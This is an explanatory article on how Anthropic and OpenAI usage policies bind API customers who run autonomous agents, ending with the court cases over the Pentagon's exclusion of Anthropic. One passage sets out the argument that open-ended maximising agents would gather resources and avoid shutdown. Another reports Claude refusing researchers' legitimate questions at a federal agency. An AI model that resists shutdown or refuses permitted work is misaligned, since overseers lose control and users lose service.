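# Usage policies for autonomous AI agents and how they are enforced against API customers

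## What a usage policy is and whom it binds

A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is the part of a contract in which a company that sells access to an AI model sets out what its customers may not do with it. The seller is usually also the model's developer, as Anthropic is for Claude and OpenAI is for the GPT models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has had rules of this kind since at least early 2021. The oldest changelog entry in its *Usage policies* (2026) concerns tweet and Instagram generators, which the company did not permit. The current text, in force since 20 November 2026, covers subjects ranging from weapons and election interference to the training of rival models.

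The rules matter more now that customers use models to act as well as to write. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can send an email, edit a file or place an order. If a customer's agent does something harmful, the model's developer can often stop it soonest, because every step the agent takes passes through the model.

### From the developer to the end user

Suppose a firm sells booking software to hotels. The software sends guests' questions to Claude and shows the answers to a receptionist. It reaches Claude through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' programs use Claude over the internet. Anthropic is the developer, the software firm is the API customer, and the receptionist is the end user.

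All of them count as users under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to anyone who submits inputs, including people who use a product with Claude inside it. The receptionist has probably never seen the policy, but it has force over her because of the firm's own promise. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the firm answers for all activity under its account, and Anthropic may suspend the firm if any of its users breaks the policy, so a software firm can lose its model because of something one of its hotels did. OpenAI's Services Agreement (the May 2025 version) similarly requires the customer not to let end users break OpenAI's policies. If an end user does, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer is slow to act.

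An agent adds no new party to this chain. Anthropic makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for keeping its actions within the policy, including actions it takes through a browser or a connected system. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) likewise make users responsible for the actions of the company's own agent features, which it calls dots.

### When a cloud company stands in between

Many firms buy models through the cloud provider that already hosts their software. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for instance, offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models and AWS as the seller of the Qwen models, which Alibaba developed. AWS treats using a third-party model as agreeing to its terms, which for Claude include the same Usage Policy that binds Anthropic's direct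 customers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also require the customer to follow the cloud provider's own policies.

It also has two possible enforcers, which have access to different information. Anthropic generally cannot see what customers send and receive through Bedrock or Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, except for models it designates as "Covered Models". Under its older terms for Vertex AI (Anthropic, 2024), Anthropic received figures such as the volume of a customer's use but none of the content, and it could require Google to suspend a customer. AWS also runs its own checks. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, apart from a temporary exemption for some customers, and its staff may review what its classifiers (automated systems that score traffic for signs of a violation) have flagged.

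With another product, Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles billing but Anthropic processes the content under its own terms. Two companies that both buy Claude through Amazon could therefore have different people reading their flagged traffic.

Resellers are the other intermediaries. OpenAI requires prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for applications built on those models. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale.

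### How the contract binds, and what it can do

Anthropic's terms require no signature and take effect when a customer first consents online or uses the service, whichever comes earlier. They incorporate the Usage Policy by reference, making it part of the contract without reprinting it, so breaking the policy is a breach of contract. Anthropic can change the terms by posting a new version, which takes effect 30 days later. Disputes that the two sides cannot settle within 45 days go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers, and the customer gives up the right to a jury.

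A developer's main advantage over a public authority is speed. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users it merely suspects of a violation, and to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. It can suspend a business customer's access if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the rules. It need only make reasonable efforts to give notice, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Ending the contract for breach is slower, requiring 30 days' written notice and a chance to fix the breach. The suspension clause is therefore the clearest basis for cutting off an API customer overnight, even if the customer experiences the cut-off as a ban.

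Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that 60 employees of a company named Belo lost access after an email cited a usage policy violation without identifying the rule. The only way to respond was a Google form. The complaint came from Belo's chief executive, so the article is weak evidence on whether Anthropic had good grounds, but it is better evidence of how little explanation a customer may get.

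Unlike a developer, a regulator in most legal systems would have to cite a law, give reasons, and defend them in court if the company objected. A developer can also forbid things that are legal. OpenAI bars real-money gambling and political campaigning, both lawful in many of the countries where it does business, and it applies the same list everywhere.

A developer has weaker enforcement powers than a regulator or prosecutor. A regulator can impose fines, legally compel people to hand over documents, and bind people who never agreed to anything, and a prosecutor can seek a prison sentence. These powers still apply when an offender changes suppliers. A developer's main penalty is to stop selling, and a customer who loses access to Claude can switch within a day to a competitor's model or to one that it has downloaded and runs itself. Anthropic can ask a customer to verify its identity and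 explain its use, but the practical sanction for refusing is again loss of access. The one serious financial penalty applies only if an outsider sues Anthropic over a use that broke the policy. The customer must then pay for the defence and the damages, and the contract's usual cap of twelve months' fees does not apply.

### One call, then a loop

An API call is one message from the customer's program to the model and one reply. The message contains the system prompt, which is the customer's standing instructions, and the conversation so far. It can also list tools, which are functions in the customer's own software that the model may request, each with a name and a short description. In the basic form of the API, the model keeps no memory between calls, so the customer's program resends the whole history each time.

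Suppose a customer owns one share and builds an agent to sell it. The system prompt reads "sell this stock by Friday for at least $500", and the tools are a price lookup, a timer and an order form. The model has no connection to the market, so on the first call it returns a tool request, a short piece of structured text that names the price lookup. The request has no effect until the customer's program reads it and runs the lookup, which returns $492. The program then makes a second call, which contains everything from the first plus this result, and the model requests the timer. An hour later the program makes a third call, and the model requests the price again. The price is now $503, so on the fourth call the model requests an order, and the program passes it to the broker. On the fifth call the program reports the sale, and the model replies in plain text that the share has been sold.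 The program finds no further tool request and stops calling the model.

The model ran on the developer's machines or a cloud provider's, and so did any classifier watching the traffic. Everything else ran on the customer's side: the loop, the tools, the stored history, the permissions and the login to the brokerage. Engineers call this surrounding code the scaffold. (Developers also host some tools themselves, web search for example, and sell agents whose loop runs on their own servers, so the line can move.)

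The division matters because the model only requests an order, and the scaffold determines whether it goes through. The customer could have written code that holds any order above $1,000 until a person approves it, and the developer would not see that code, only the requests and any results sent back.

### Goals with an end and goals without one

If the system prompt is changed to "make as much money as you can" and everything else stays the same, the loop works exactly as before but no longer has a natural place to stop.

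Scoring each instruction shows the difference. The stock instruction scores 1 if the share sells by Friday for $500 or more, and 0 otherwise. Once the share has sold at $503, the score is 1 and no further action can raise it. The money instruction scores one point per dollar, so a higher score is always possible. An open-ended maximising agent has the second kind of instruction, which is to get as much of something as possible, with no target, budget or end date at which to stop. An agent told to "make as much as you can from this $1,000 by Friday" still maximises, but it falls outside the definition because it has to stop on Friday.

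Some researchers worry that open-ended goals give AI agents reason to acquire resources and avoid being stopped. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. Almost any goal of the form "as much as possible" is easier to pursue with more money, computing power, accounts and time, so a capable agent has reason to gather them whatever it is maximising. It also has reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it could then make no further progress. The argument assumes an agent that takes its instruction literally and plans well. A model trained to be helpful usually reads "as much as you can" as a sensible employee would, taking into account the law and the boss's likely objections, but that reading may not hold up over thousands of unsupervised calls. A fixed target, such as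 selling a share by Friday, doesn't remove the problem entirely, because an agent that wants to be as certain as possible of making the sale could keep taking precautions until the deadline. After that, it would have no reason to continue.

Many ordinary businesses would write the open-ended version because firms already talk that way. Owners ask sales staff to bring in as much as they can, and a fund manager who hit her target in June and stopped working until January would lose her job. Google offers advertisers a bidding setting called "Maximize conversions", although it works within a daily budget. Few companies have any reason to decide in advance how much is enough, so the wording alone is almost no evidence of bad intent.

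### Acts, uses and goals

Enforcement becomes confused when people don't distinguish between forbidden acts, high-stakes uses and unlimited goals, any of which can occur without the others. A forbidden act is something the developer bars outright, such as breaking into a computer system. A high-stakes use is one that can materially affect someone's health, rights, money, work, housing or safety. Developers allow many of these uses on conditions, chiefly human review, in which a person with authority to change the result checks it before it takes effect. Whether a goal is unlimited depends on the instruction, regardless of what the agent does.

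| Instruction to the agent | Forbidden act | High-stakes use | Unlimited goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into this competitor's server and copy its price list | Yes | No | No |
| Decide which of these 40 loan applications to refuse | No | Yes | No |
| Run this T-shirt shop and make as much profit as you can | No | No | Yes |
| Invest my mother's savings and make as much as you can | No | Yes | Yes |

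The sale of the $500 share is harder to classify than any of these. Anthropic counts a personalised recommendation to buy or sell a particular investment as high-risk, but exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made, and here the owner has already decided to sell. OpenAI asks for human review of financial actions that materially affect someone, which selling one share probably does not. However, OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* prohibits ChatGPT Agent users from automating any stock trading. That rule does not cover API customers, so a sale that breaks the rules in ChatGPT Agent can comply with them when made through the API.

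Neither company has a rule for the last column of the table. The closest thing is OpenAI's requirement that users of dots set "clear instructions and appropriate limits". OpenAI wrote that clause for its own agent features, and it is unclear whether it extends to an agent that a customer builds on the API. OpenAI also does not define an appropriate limit.

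## Writing the rules: what agents may not be used for

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their usage policies in October 2026. Teknofilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its version on 8 October, effective 12 November. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) quotes the company giving the same date. OpenAI published its revision on 21 October, effective 20 November.

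Both companies apply their general rules to whatever an agent does instead of writing a separate code for agents, and they add conditions for work that could seriously affect a person. The general rules already cover much of the possible misuse, because they banned fraud, hacking and fake accounts for anyone using a model before agents became common.

### Forbidden acts

Anthropic groups its outright prohibitions under 15 headings, including weapons and child safety, and calls them Universal Usage Standards because they bind every customer. The ones that matter most for agents cover things a program can do unattended. An agent may not search someone's network for security holes without the owner's permission, flood a server with traffic to knock it offline, post fake reviews, send spam or open Anthropic accounts automatically. The standards also prohibit breaking any law that applies where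 the user is, so an agent that fixes prices with a competitor's agent would probably break the policy, even though Anthropic never mentions price-fixing.

Anthropic forbids behaviour that circumvents "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", which could rule out many ordinary agents. Many websites' terms ban automated visitors, so a shopping agent that logs into such a site to compare prices may put its owner in breach of Anthropic's policy as well as the site's terms. Whether it breaches Anthropic's policy depends on what "circumvent" means. Ignoring a ban in a site's terms is arguably different from defeating its bot detection, and Anthropic doesn't explain which it means.

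OpenAI gives most of its prohibitions a few words each. It bars "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" without examples like Anthropic's, so customers have to guess more about what is banned, and OpenAI's reviewers have more discretion. Its rule on rival models is far more detailed. Customers may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to help train a model meant as a substitute, including by writing training tasks, scoring answers or filtering data. Because the rule depends on the purpose of the work, an engineering agent could break it while doing routine data cleaning.

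Anthropic's clause making customers responsible for their agents is two sentences long and adds nothing to the list of forbidden acts. The duty does not depend on what the customer intended or knew, so a customer whose agent sends phishing emails can't argue that he only asked it to find new clients. OpenAI's general policy does not mention agents, and the company's nearest equivalent is the clause in its service terms that makes users responsible for dots.

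### Decisions about people

Many of the things businesses want agents to do are legal but can harm people. Anthropic lists 11 areas where this applies, among them medical treatment, credit, housing, employment and public benefits, and sets requirements for any recommendation the model makes in them. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone acts on it. That person needs training or experience in the field, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved, but need not name Claude.

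Suppose a firm has an agent that ranks 200 job applications and emails the candidates it rejects. A recruiter has to review the ranking and be able to reorder it before any email goes out, and the candidates have to be told about the AI. If the agent sends 150 rejections overnight and the recruiter reads the log in the morning, the firm has broken the rule. It's less clear whether the firm complies if the recruiter clicks "approve" 200 times in two minutes. The word "meaningfully" presumably excludes that, but Anthropic sets no minimum for the review.

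Where the law allows it, an agent may pay an insurance claim in full or grant a public benefit without human review, because the outcome wholly favours the person. It could pay a $900 claim on its own, but would need a person's review to pay only $600 of it. The exception does not extend to loans or jobs. An agent needs the same review to approve a mortgage as to refuse one, which makes some sense because a loan can harm someone who can't repay it.

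OpenAI has a similar rule in one clause, which forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It lists 12 areas as examples, most of which overlap with Anthropic's. The clause does not specify who may do the review, what training they need, whether they must be able to change the result, or whether one look at a batch is enough. It has no exception for favourable outcomes and no general duty to tell the person affected. OpenAI separately requires a licensed professional's "appropriate involvement" when a customer builds a tool that gives advice requiring a licence.

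### From "decisions" to "actions"

The word "actions" in that clause is new. OpenAI's policy in November 2025 barred automating high-stakes "decisions", and ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms and compares successive copies, found the same wording in late July 2026. The new text covers both decisions and actions, such as transactions and submissions, if they materially affect someone's rights, safety, important interests or access to essential services.

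The change hardly matters for a chatbot, which produces text that somebody else acts on, but it can determine whether a customer using an agent is complying. For example, a bank manager might decide to close the credit lines of 300 customers with three missed payments and tell an agent to work through the list. Under the old wording, the bank could say that the manager made the only decision and the agent just carried it out. Under the new wording, a person has to review each closure because it is a transaction that materially affects someone's credit. The manager might reply that approving the list was the review, and that might be enough because OpenAI doesn't define the term.

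Anthropic, by contrast, exempts "carrying out a decision a person has already made" and applying a fixed rule where the model exercises no judgment about the individual. The same bank could therefore run the same agent on Claude without any further check.

OpenAI's changelog describes the revision as having "clarified" its requirements for high-stakes uses. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) calls them stricter. The text supports Infobae's reading, because a customer who complied with the old clause could break the new one without changing anything. OpenAI's rule covers only actions that affect someone "materially", though, while Anthropic's credit rule applies to a loan of any size.

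### Equipment that can injure people

Anthropic's most demanding rules apply when the model's output drives hardware without a person approving each movement. They cover equipment that can move through places where people may be, apply enough force to injure, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems such as fire alarms, or run an industrial process where a fault could hurt someone.

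A qualified individual must be able to watch such equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, when that person steps in or when the connection to Anthropic drops. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must enforce safety limits such as maximum speed, force or dose. For example, if the model commands a warehouse robot's arm to swing at twice the permitted speed, the arm's controller blocks the command.

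Household devices are exempt if the worst they can do is cause discomfort or inconvenience, so a customer can let an agent run the thermostat. The exemption also covers any setup in which a qualified person reviews the commands before the machine executes them.

These duties are new, although Teknofilo describes most of the October changes as clarifications of existing limits. Teknofilo links the duties to the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. Anthropic has opened a research preview of the standard to scientific labs and advanced manufacturers, whose agents can use it to run microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms in parallel. So the company wrote the rules at about the time it began helping customers connect Claude to machines.

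OpenAI has no equivalent rule. Its list of sensitive areas includes critical infrastructure and the safety components of products, so some automated control of machinery needs human review, but nobody is required to be able to stop the machinery.

### How the companies explain the rules to people who run agents

Both companies have also published guidance for people who run agents. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), a help article last dated 16 March, gives examples under four headings: surveillance, harmful content, scaled abuse and unauthorised access to systems.

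The section on scaled abuse is the most useful because many of its examples become violations only at high volume. Reporting an abusive post is a normal use of a website, but an agent that files thousands of reports to get someone's account removed is attacking the account's owner. Calling a crisis helpline or voting in an online poll can also become abuse when done at scale. Anthropic therefore restricts scale only for particular acts. It doesn't cap how many emails an agent may send, provided they aren't spam.

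Another example is hard to parse. Anthropic tells users not to have agents engage in "unauthorized, illegal, or fraudulent financial transactions (such as brokerage or investment advisory activities)". Read literally, this makes brokerage itself an example of an illegal transaction. It more likely means that agents must not act as unlicensed brokers for other people, so a customer could still use an agent to trade her own shares. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which introduced the article, states that the article does not replace or supersede the policy, so the policy's wording should settle any doubt.

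OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) addresses users of one product, an agent inside ChatGPT that acts on their behalf. It prohibits fake storefronts, false testimonials and concealing the role of AI. It also bars automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement", which sounds looser than "human review". The rule against automated investment transactions has no such exception, so adding a reviewer would not make them acceptable. The guidance also refers to "actions like stock trading", so OpenAI was regulating its own agent's actions 15 months before the policy that binds API customers used the word.

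### The two policies compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 12 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Clause on agents | Users must ensure their agents comply, including when they act through tools and browsers | None in the general policy; the service terms make users responsible for OpenAI's own agents |
| High-stakes clause | Recommendations in 11 listed areas, and six kinds of physical action | Actions that materially affect a person, with 12 areas as examples |
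| Human review | By a qualified person who can change the result, before it takes effect | Required but not defined |
| Telling the person affected | Required for advice and decisions | No general duty |
| Ability to stop the agent | Required for equipment that could injure people; no rule for software | No rule |
| Limit on goal, budget or run time | None | None in the general policy; users of dots must set "appropriate limits" |

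Both companies restrict what an agent may be used for. OpenAI bans training substitute models, and Anthropic bans developing weapons. Neither company limits how far an agent may go in pursuing an allowed purpose, including how much it spends or how long it runs. A customer could let an agent sell T-shirts for a year with the customer's whole bank balance and comply with both policies, provided that the agent did nothing forbidden along the way.

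OpenAI's rule on election campaigns comes closest to limiting scale for its own sake. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids anyone to use its services to write campaign messages at scale, automate their distribution or choose which voter gets which message. Targeted campaign messages remain forbidden "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". A workflow would break the policy even if every message were true and lawful. The rule is evidently against automation as such, but OpenAI has written one like it only for this subject. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

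The lack of a requirement that someone be able to stop a software agent is easier to confirm, because Anthropic explicitly ties that requirement to physical actions. An automated forklift needs someone able to stop it, while an agent with permission to delete a company's customer database does not. How agents work partly explains the difference. A forklift that loses its connection still has momentum and perhaps a load in the air, whereas a software agent that loses its connection to the model can't choose a next step. The customer can usually end the program, and the developer can suspend the account, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and neither company requires customers to have anyone watching. Human review doesn't guarantee a way to stop an agent either, because a recruiter who approves a list of rejections doesn't necessarily have the means to halt the agent that wrote it.

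### The exemption for business operations

Anthropic lists "business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual" among its examples of work that is related to a high-risk recommendation without being one. This mostly clarifies the existing policy, since ordinary business decisions outside the 11 areas never needed review.

The exemption still covers a large share of what companies do. An agent may set prices, order stock, bid for advertising or choose between suppliers without human review. It may probably invest the company's own spare cash too, since no particular person receives the advice, though Anthropic doesn't address the case. The exemption doesn't cover setting an employee's shifts, hours or pay, because that is on the list of employment decisions. The 11 areas matter more than the wording of the exemption. Refusing a refund, for example, is a decision about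 a specific individual, but an agent can do it without review because refunds aren't in any of the areas.

The exemption removes only the review and disclosure duties. The universal prohibitions still apply, and an agent that talks to the public must identify itself as an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

OpenAI's clause also excludes most dealings between companies, but it does so by protecting "a person's" rights and interests. It is unclear whether a company could count as a person, as it does in many legal settings. If it could, an agent that cut off a small supplier might need human review under OpenAI's policy but not under Anthropic's.

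### What changed between 2024 and late 2026

Anthropic's rules used to focus mainly on the content users generate, and now also focus on what they do with the models. The policy published in June 2024 had no section on agents and mentioned them only to require that chatbots and external-facing agents identify themselves as AI. It told users not to "generate content for" fraud. The current text forbids them to "undertake, facilitate, or generate content for" it, which reflects what the models can now do. In 2024, people who used Claude for fraud mostly had it write something and sent the messages themselves.

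The revision that took effect in September 2025 was the first to address agents directly. Anthropic cited rapid advances in agents' abilities, including those of its own tools Claude Code and Computer Use, and warned of scaled abuse, malware and cyber attacks. It responded with a new section on breaking into computers and networks, and with the help article on agents.

Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reports three reasons for the latest revision: more capable models, new patterns of misuse over the previous year, and a need for clearer examples of how the rules apply to Claude's autonomous tasks. The revision adds few such examples for software agents. Most of the new detail covers weapons, surveillance, deceptive campaigns, high-risk advice and hardware. Anthropic can now act if it suspects a violation, whereas in 2024 it could act if it learned of one. ConductAtlas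 also found that the October text added warnings and limits as penalties, alongside throttling, suspension and termination.

The scope of the human review rule has changed twice, and the exemption for business operations came out of those changes. In 2024 the rule applied to advice given to the public and to decisions about an individual. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it applied only when outputs were "consumer-facing", and not between businesses. A company selling CV-screening software to employers could have argued that it dealt only with businesses and so owed applicants nothing. That argument no longer works, because the 2026 rule depends on whether the output concerns a specific individual, and the text names candidate screening. According to Teknofilo, Anthropic says that the duties already existed and that it rewrote the section because users kept asking whether their case was covered.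 They may have had to ask partly because the 2025 announcement excluded business-to-business uses.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on elections have diverged. Anthropic banned campaigning and lobbying outright in 2024, then narrowed the ban in 2025 to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the general ban on targeting in October 2026. A campaign could now use a Claude agent to write a different honest email for each group of voters, as long as it does not misuse their data or hide that the messages are automated. Doing the same with an agent built on an OpenAI model would break OpenAI's policy.

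### Rules about acts and rules about autonomy

Apart from a few special cases, both companies regulate what an agent does and leave its degree of independence to the customer. There is a good case for this, because independence is a poor guide to harm. A cap on run time would stop an almost harmless autonomous agent that checks a server's logs every minute for a year, but not one that builds a fake bank login page in ten minutes under close human direction.

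A cap would also be hard to define. The loop runs in the customer's program, so if Anthropic limited agents to 24 hours, a customer could end the run at 23 hours, save the agent's notes and start a new run from them. It's not obvious to Anthropic that the two runs are one agent.

OpenAI used to review the design of customers' applications. In October 2022 it adopted what it called an "outcomes-based approach", according to its changelog. About two weeks later it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and relied on monitoring for violations instead.

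The main weakness of rules about acts is that they depend on somebody knowing what the agent will do. A customer who plans a fraud can read in the policy that it is forbidden, but one whose agent discovers on its own that fake reviews raise sales may learn of the violation only after the reviews are up. Anthropic holds both customers responsible, which is a fair enough way to assign blame. But the policy tells the careless customer only that his agent must comply, and gives no instruction to follow beforehand, such as making sure someone would notice a violation.

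For hardware, Anthropic requires a person who can stop the machine and limits the model cannot override. These requirements apply before a robot has injured anyone and regardless of its purpose. The same approach would translate to software fairly directly. Someone would need to be able to watch the agent and halt it, and the customer's own code would need to cap spending or deletions. The customer could then give the agent any goal.

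Requiring the caps could be useful even though Anthropic couldn't check compliance, since the caps would sit in code it never sees. It already requires a recruiter to read the list of rejections and someone to stand near the forklift, and it can't see whether either happens. Customers who want to keep their access have some reason to obey rules even when nobody can see them break one, and a written duty gives Anthropic grounds to act after an accident.

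A more serious difficulty is deciding which agents the duty should cover. Anyone can look at a machine and judge whether it could crush a hand, which is roughly how Anthropic's six categories work. Software is harder to judge this way, because an agent that sends email could be confirming dentist appointments or running a scam with the same tools and nearly the same code. A duty covering every agent that can send email would fall mostly on harmless businesses. A narrower duty would need a list of dangerous permissions, perhaps moving money, deleting records or creating accounts, and neither company has written one.

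## Deciding who gets access and on what terms

A developer has to know what permissions an agent has before limiting them, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the customer before the agent runs. OpenAI asked API customers about their applications until 2022.

### Review before launch

In March 2021 OpenAI added "detailed case-by-case requirements" to what it then called its use case guidelines. By November the guidelines also listed uses that OpenAI almost always approved and uses that it disallowed. In March 2022 it reorganised them as "App Review", and in June it sorted applications into categories with requirements for each. Developers applied for approval and launched once they received it.

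Under that system, OpenAI knew what a customer claimed to be building before the public could use it, and could refuse to allow it. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for approval, so OpenAI might receive a submission for a product that was already running. After registration ended on 9 November, it learned about most applications only from their traffic, which it monitored with automated and manual methods.

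OpenAI didn't give a reason in its changelog for dropping application review, but it released ChatGPT three weeks later, and reviewing every application by hand would soon have become very expensive. The change also let honest developers start at once. The old system had mostly burdened them, since a fraudster could describe something harmless. Even an accurate description could go out of date the day after approval if the customer rewrote the system prompt, whereas a penalty based on traffic depends on what the application did.

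By giving up review, OpenAI lost the chance to ask customers about things it can't learn from their traffic. A reviewer of the T-shirt shop's agent could have asked how much it was allowed to spend and who could switch it off. Through monitoring, OpenAI can see the instruction to make as much profit as possible, but not whether the shop has capped the spending. Giving up review probably mattered little for chatbots, whose main risk is what they write, but it matters more for agents, because much of their risk depends on permissions that OpenAI can't see.

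### What a new customer has to show

Today's checks are mostly about who the customer is and where they are. Anthropic forbids attempts to get around its sign-up process and paying with stolen or fraudulent cards. Customers must be in a supported region, and they may not pass access on to anyone outside those regions. A booking software firm in a supported country could therefore break the rules by selling its product to a hotel in an unsupported one.

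Identity checks can follow. Anthropic has the right to ask customers who they are and how they use Claude, which is its closest equivalent to the old app review but happens only if Anthropic decides to ask. OpenAI's business terms forbid customers to share login credentials or to resell or lease access to an account. Without rules like these, an identity check would mean little, because the person who passed it could hand the account to somebody else.

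The developer can't tell from identity checks what an agent will do, because a company can prove its name, address and bank details and then give its agent any goal.

### Programmes that relax the safeguards

Some customers need a closer check because the developer's safeguards can block their legitimate work. Suppose a hospital's security team asks Claude to look for holes in the hospital's network. Anthropic's policy allows this because the hospital owns the network. However, the request may look much like an attacker's, so Anthropic's real-time safeguards may block or limit the answer. Anthropic says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

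Customers doing security work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users adjusted safeguards. A Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Each programme has its own eligibility criteria, but the usage policy doesn't include them or the number of customers who have applied or been admitted. OpenAI has a comparable programme for security work called Trusted Access for Cyber.

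Admission to the programme changes what the safeguards block but not what the policy forbids. If the hospital's team used Claude against a neighbouring clinic's network without permission, it would break the policy just as an unverified customer would. The policy doesn't make admission depend on how the customer runs its agents. A verified team could therefore leave an agent searching its network for months with weaker safeguards than other customers have, unless the programme's terms prevent it.

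### Services that pass access on

Checking a customer is less useful if that customer provides model access to thousands of others. OpenAI addressed this in October 2026 by requiring "model-access intermediary" platforms to get prior approval.

For example, a website might sell a single login for models from a dozen developers. OpenAI would see one account carrying the traffic of people it has never checked. If one of them committed fraud through the account, OpenAI might have to choose between suspending everybody and relying on the website to find the culprit. Prior approval lets OpenAI ask how the website checks its users, although the company hasn't published what it asks or what would make it refuse.

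The hotel software would be exempt because it is an application built on a model. A platform on which customers build their own agents is harder to classify. If its customers write the system prompt, choose the tools and set the goal, they have nearly everything a direct API customer has. The platform's operator could argue that the model is just one component of its product. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle whether such a platform is exempt, which matters because the customers, rather than the operator, would decide whether an agent has a stopping point.

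Anthropic's ban on unauthorised resale also covers services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them.

### Exceptions by negotiation

Both companies can also change the rules for a particular customer. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception after considering who they are, what they propose, which safeguards apply and what they promise. The exception covers only that partner and that use, under the agreed conditions. OpenAI must also review and approve any use of its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement before it begins. OpenAI has therefore brought back a form of the 2021 review for a small number of customers.

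Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if the company judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The best-documented test of such an arrangement is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

Most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The Claude Gov policy always prohibited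 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means attacks in which a machine rather than a person decides to kill.

The general policies have no limit for software comparable to the ban on autonomous warfare. Anthropic accepted military use and said it had never objected to a particular operation, but it did object to Claude acting without a person in control.

### What each side wanted

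In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that limiting Claude to lawful uses would not be enough, because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

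The Pentagon argued that elected officials and their appointees decide how the military operates, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, a military would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during an attack.

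On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

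### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a proper hearing. The law in her case, Section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that description.

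Anthropic won partly by showing that it had no technical means of enforcing its own usage policy. The government had first suggested that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a deployed model, or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The court described the usage limits as "purely contractual".

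The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. The majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order.

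The majority relied on signs that Claude might not cooperate. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two. Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The court thought it reasonable to worry that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths.

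Both pieces of evidence look weaker in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's account. The refusals it describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the case of the operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a software supplier, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. However, the appeals court was asking only whether the Pentagon's judgment was reasonable, and it could find that it was without finding the Pentagon's worry likely to come true.

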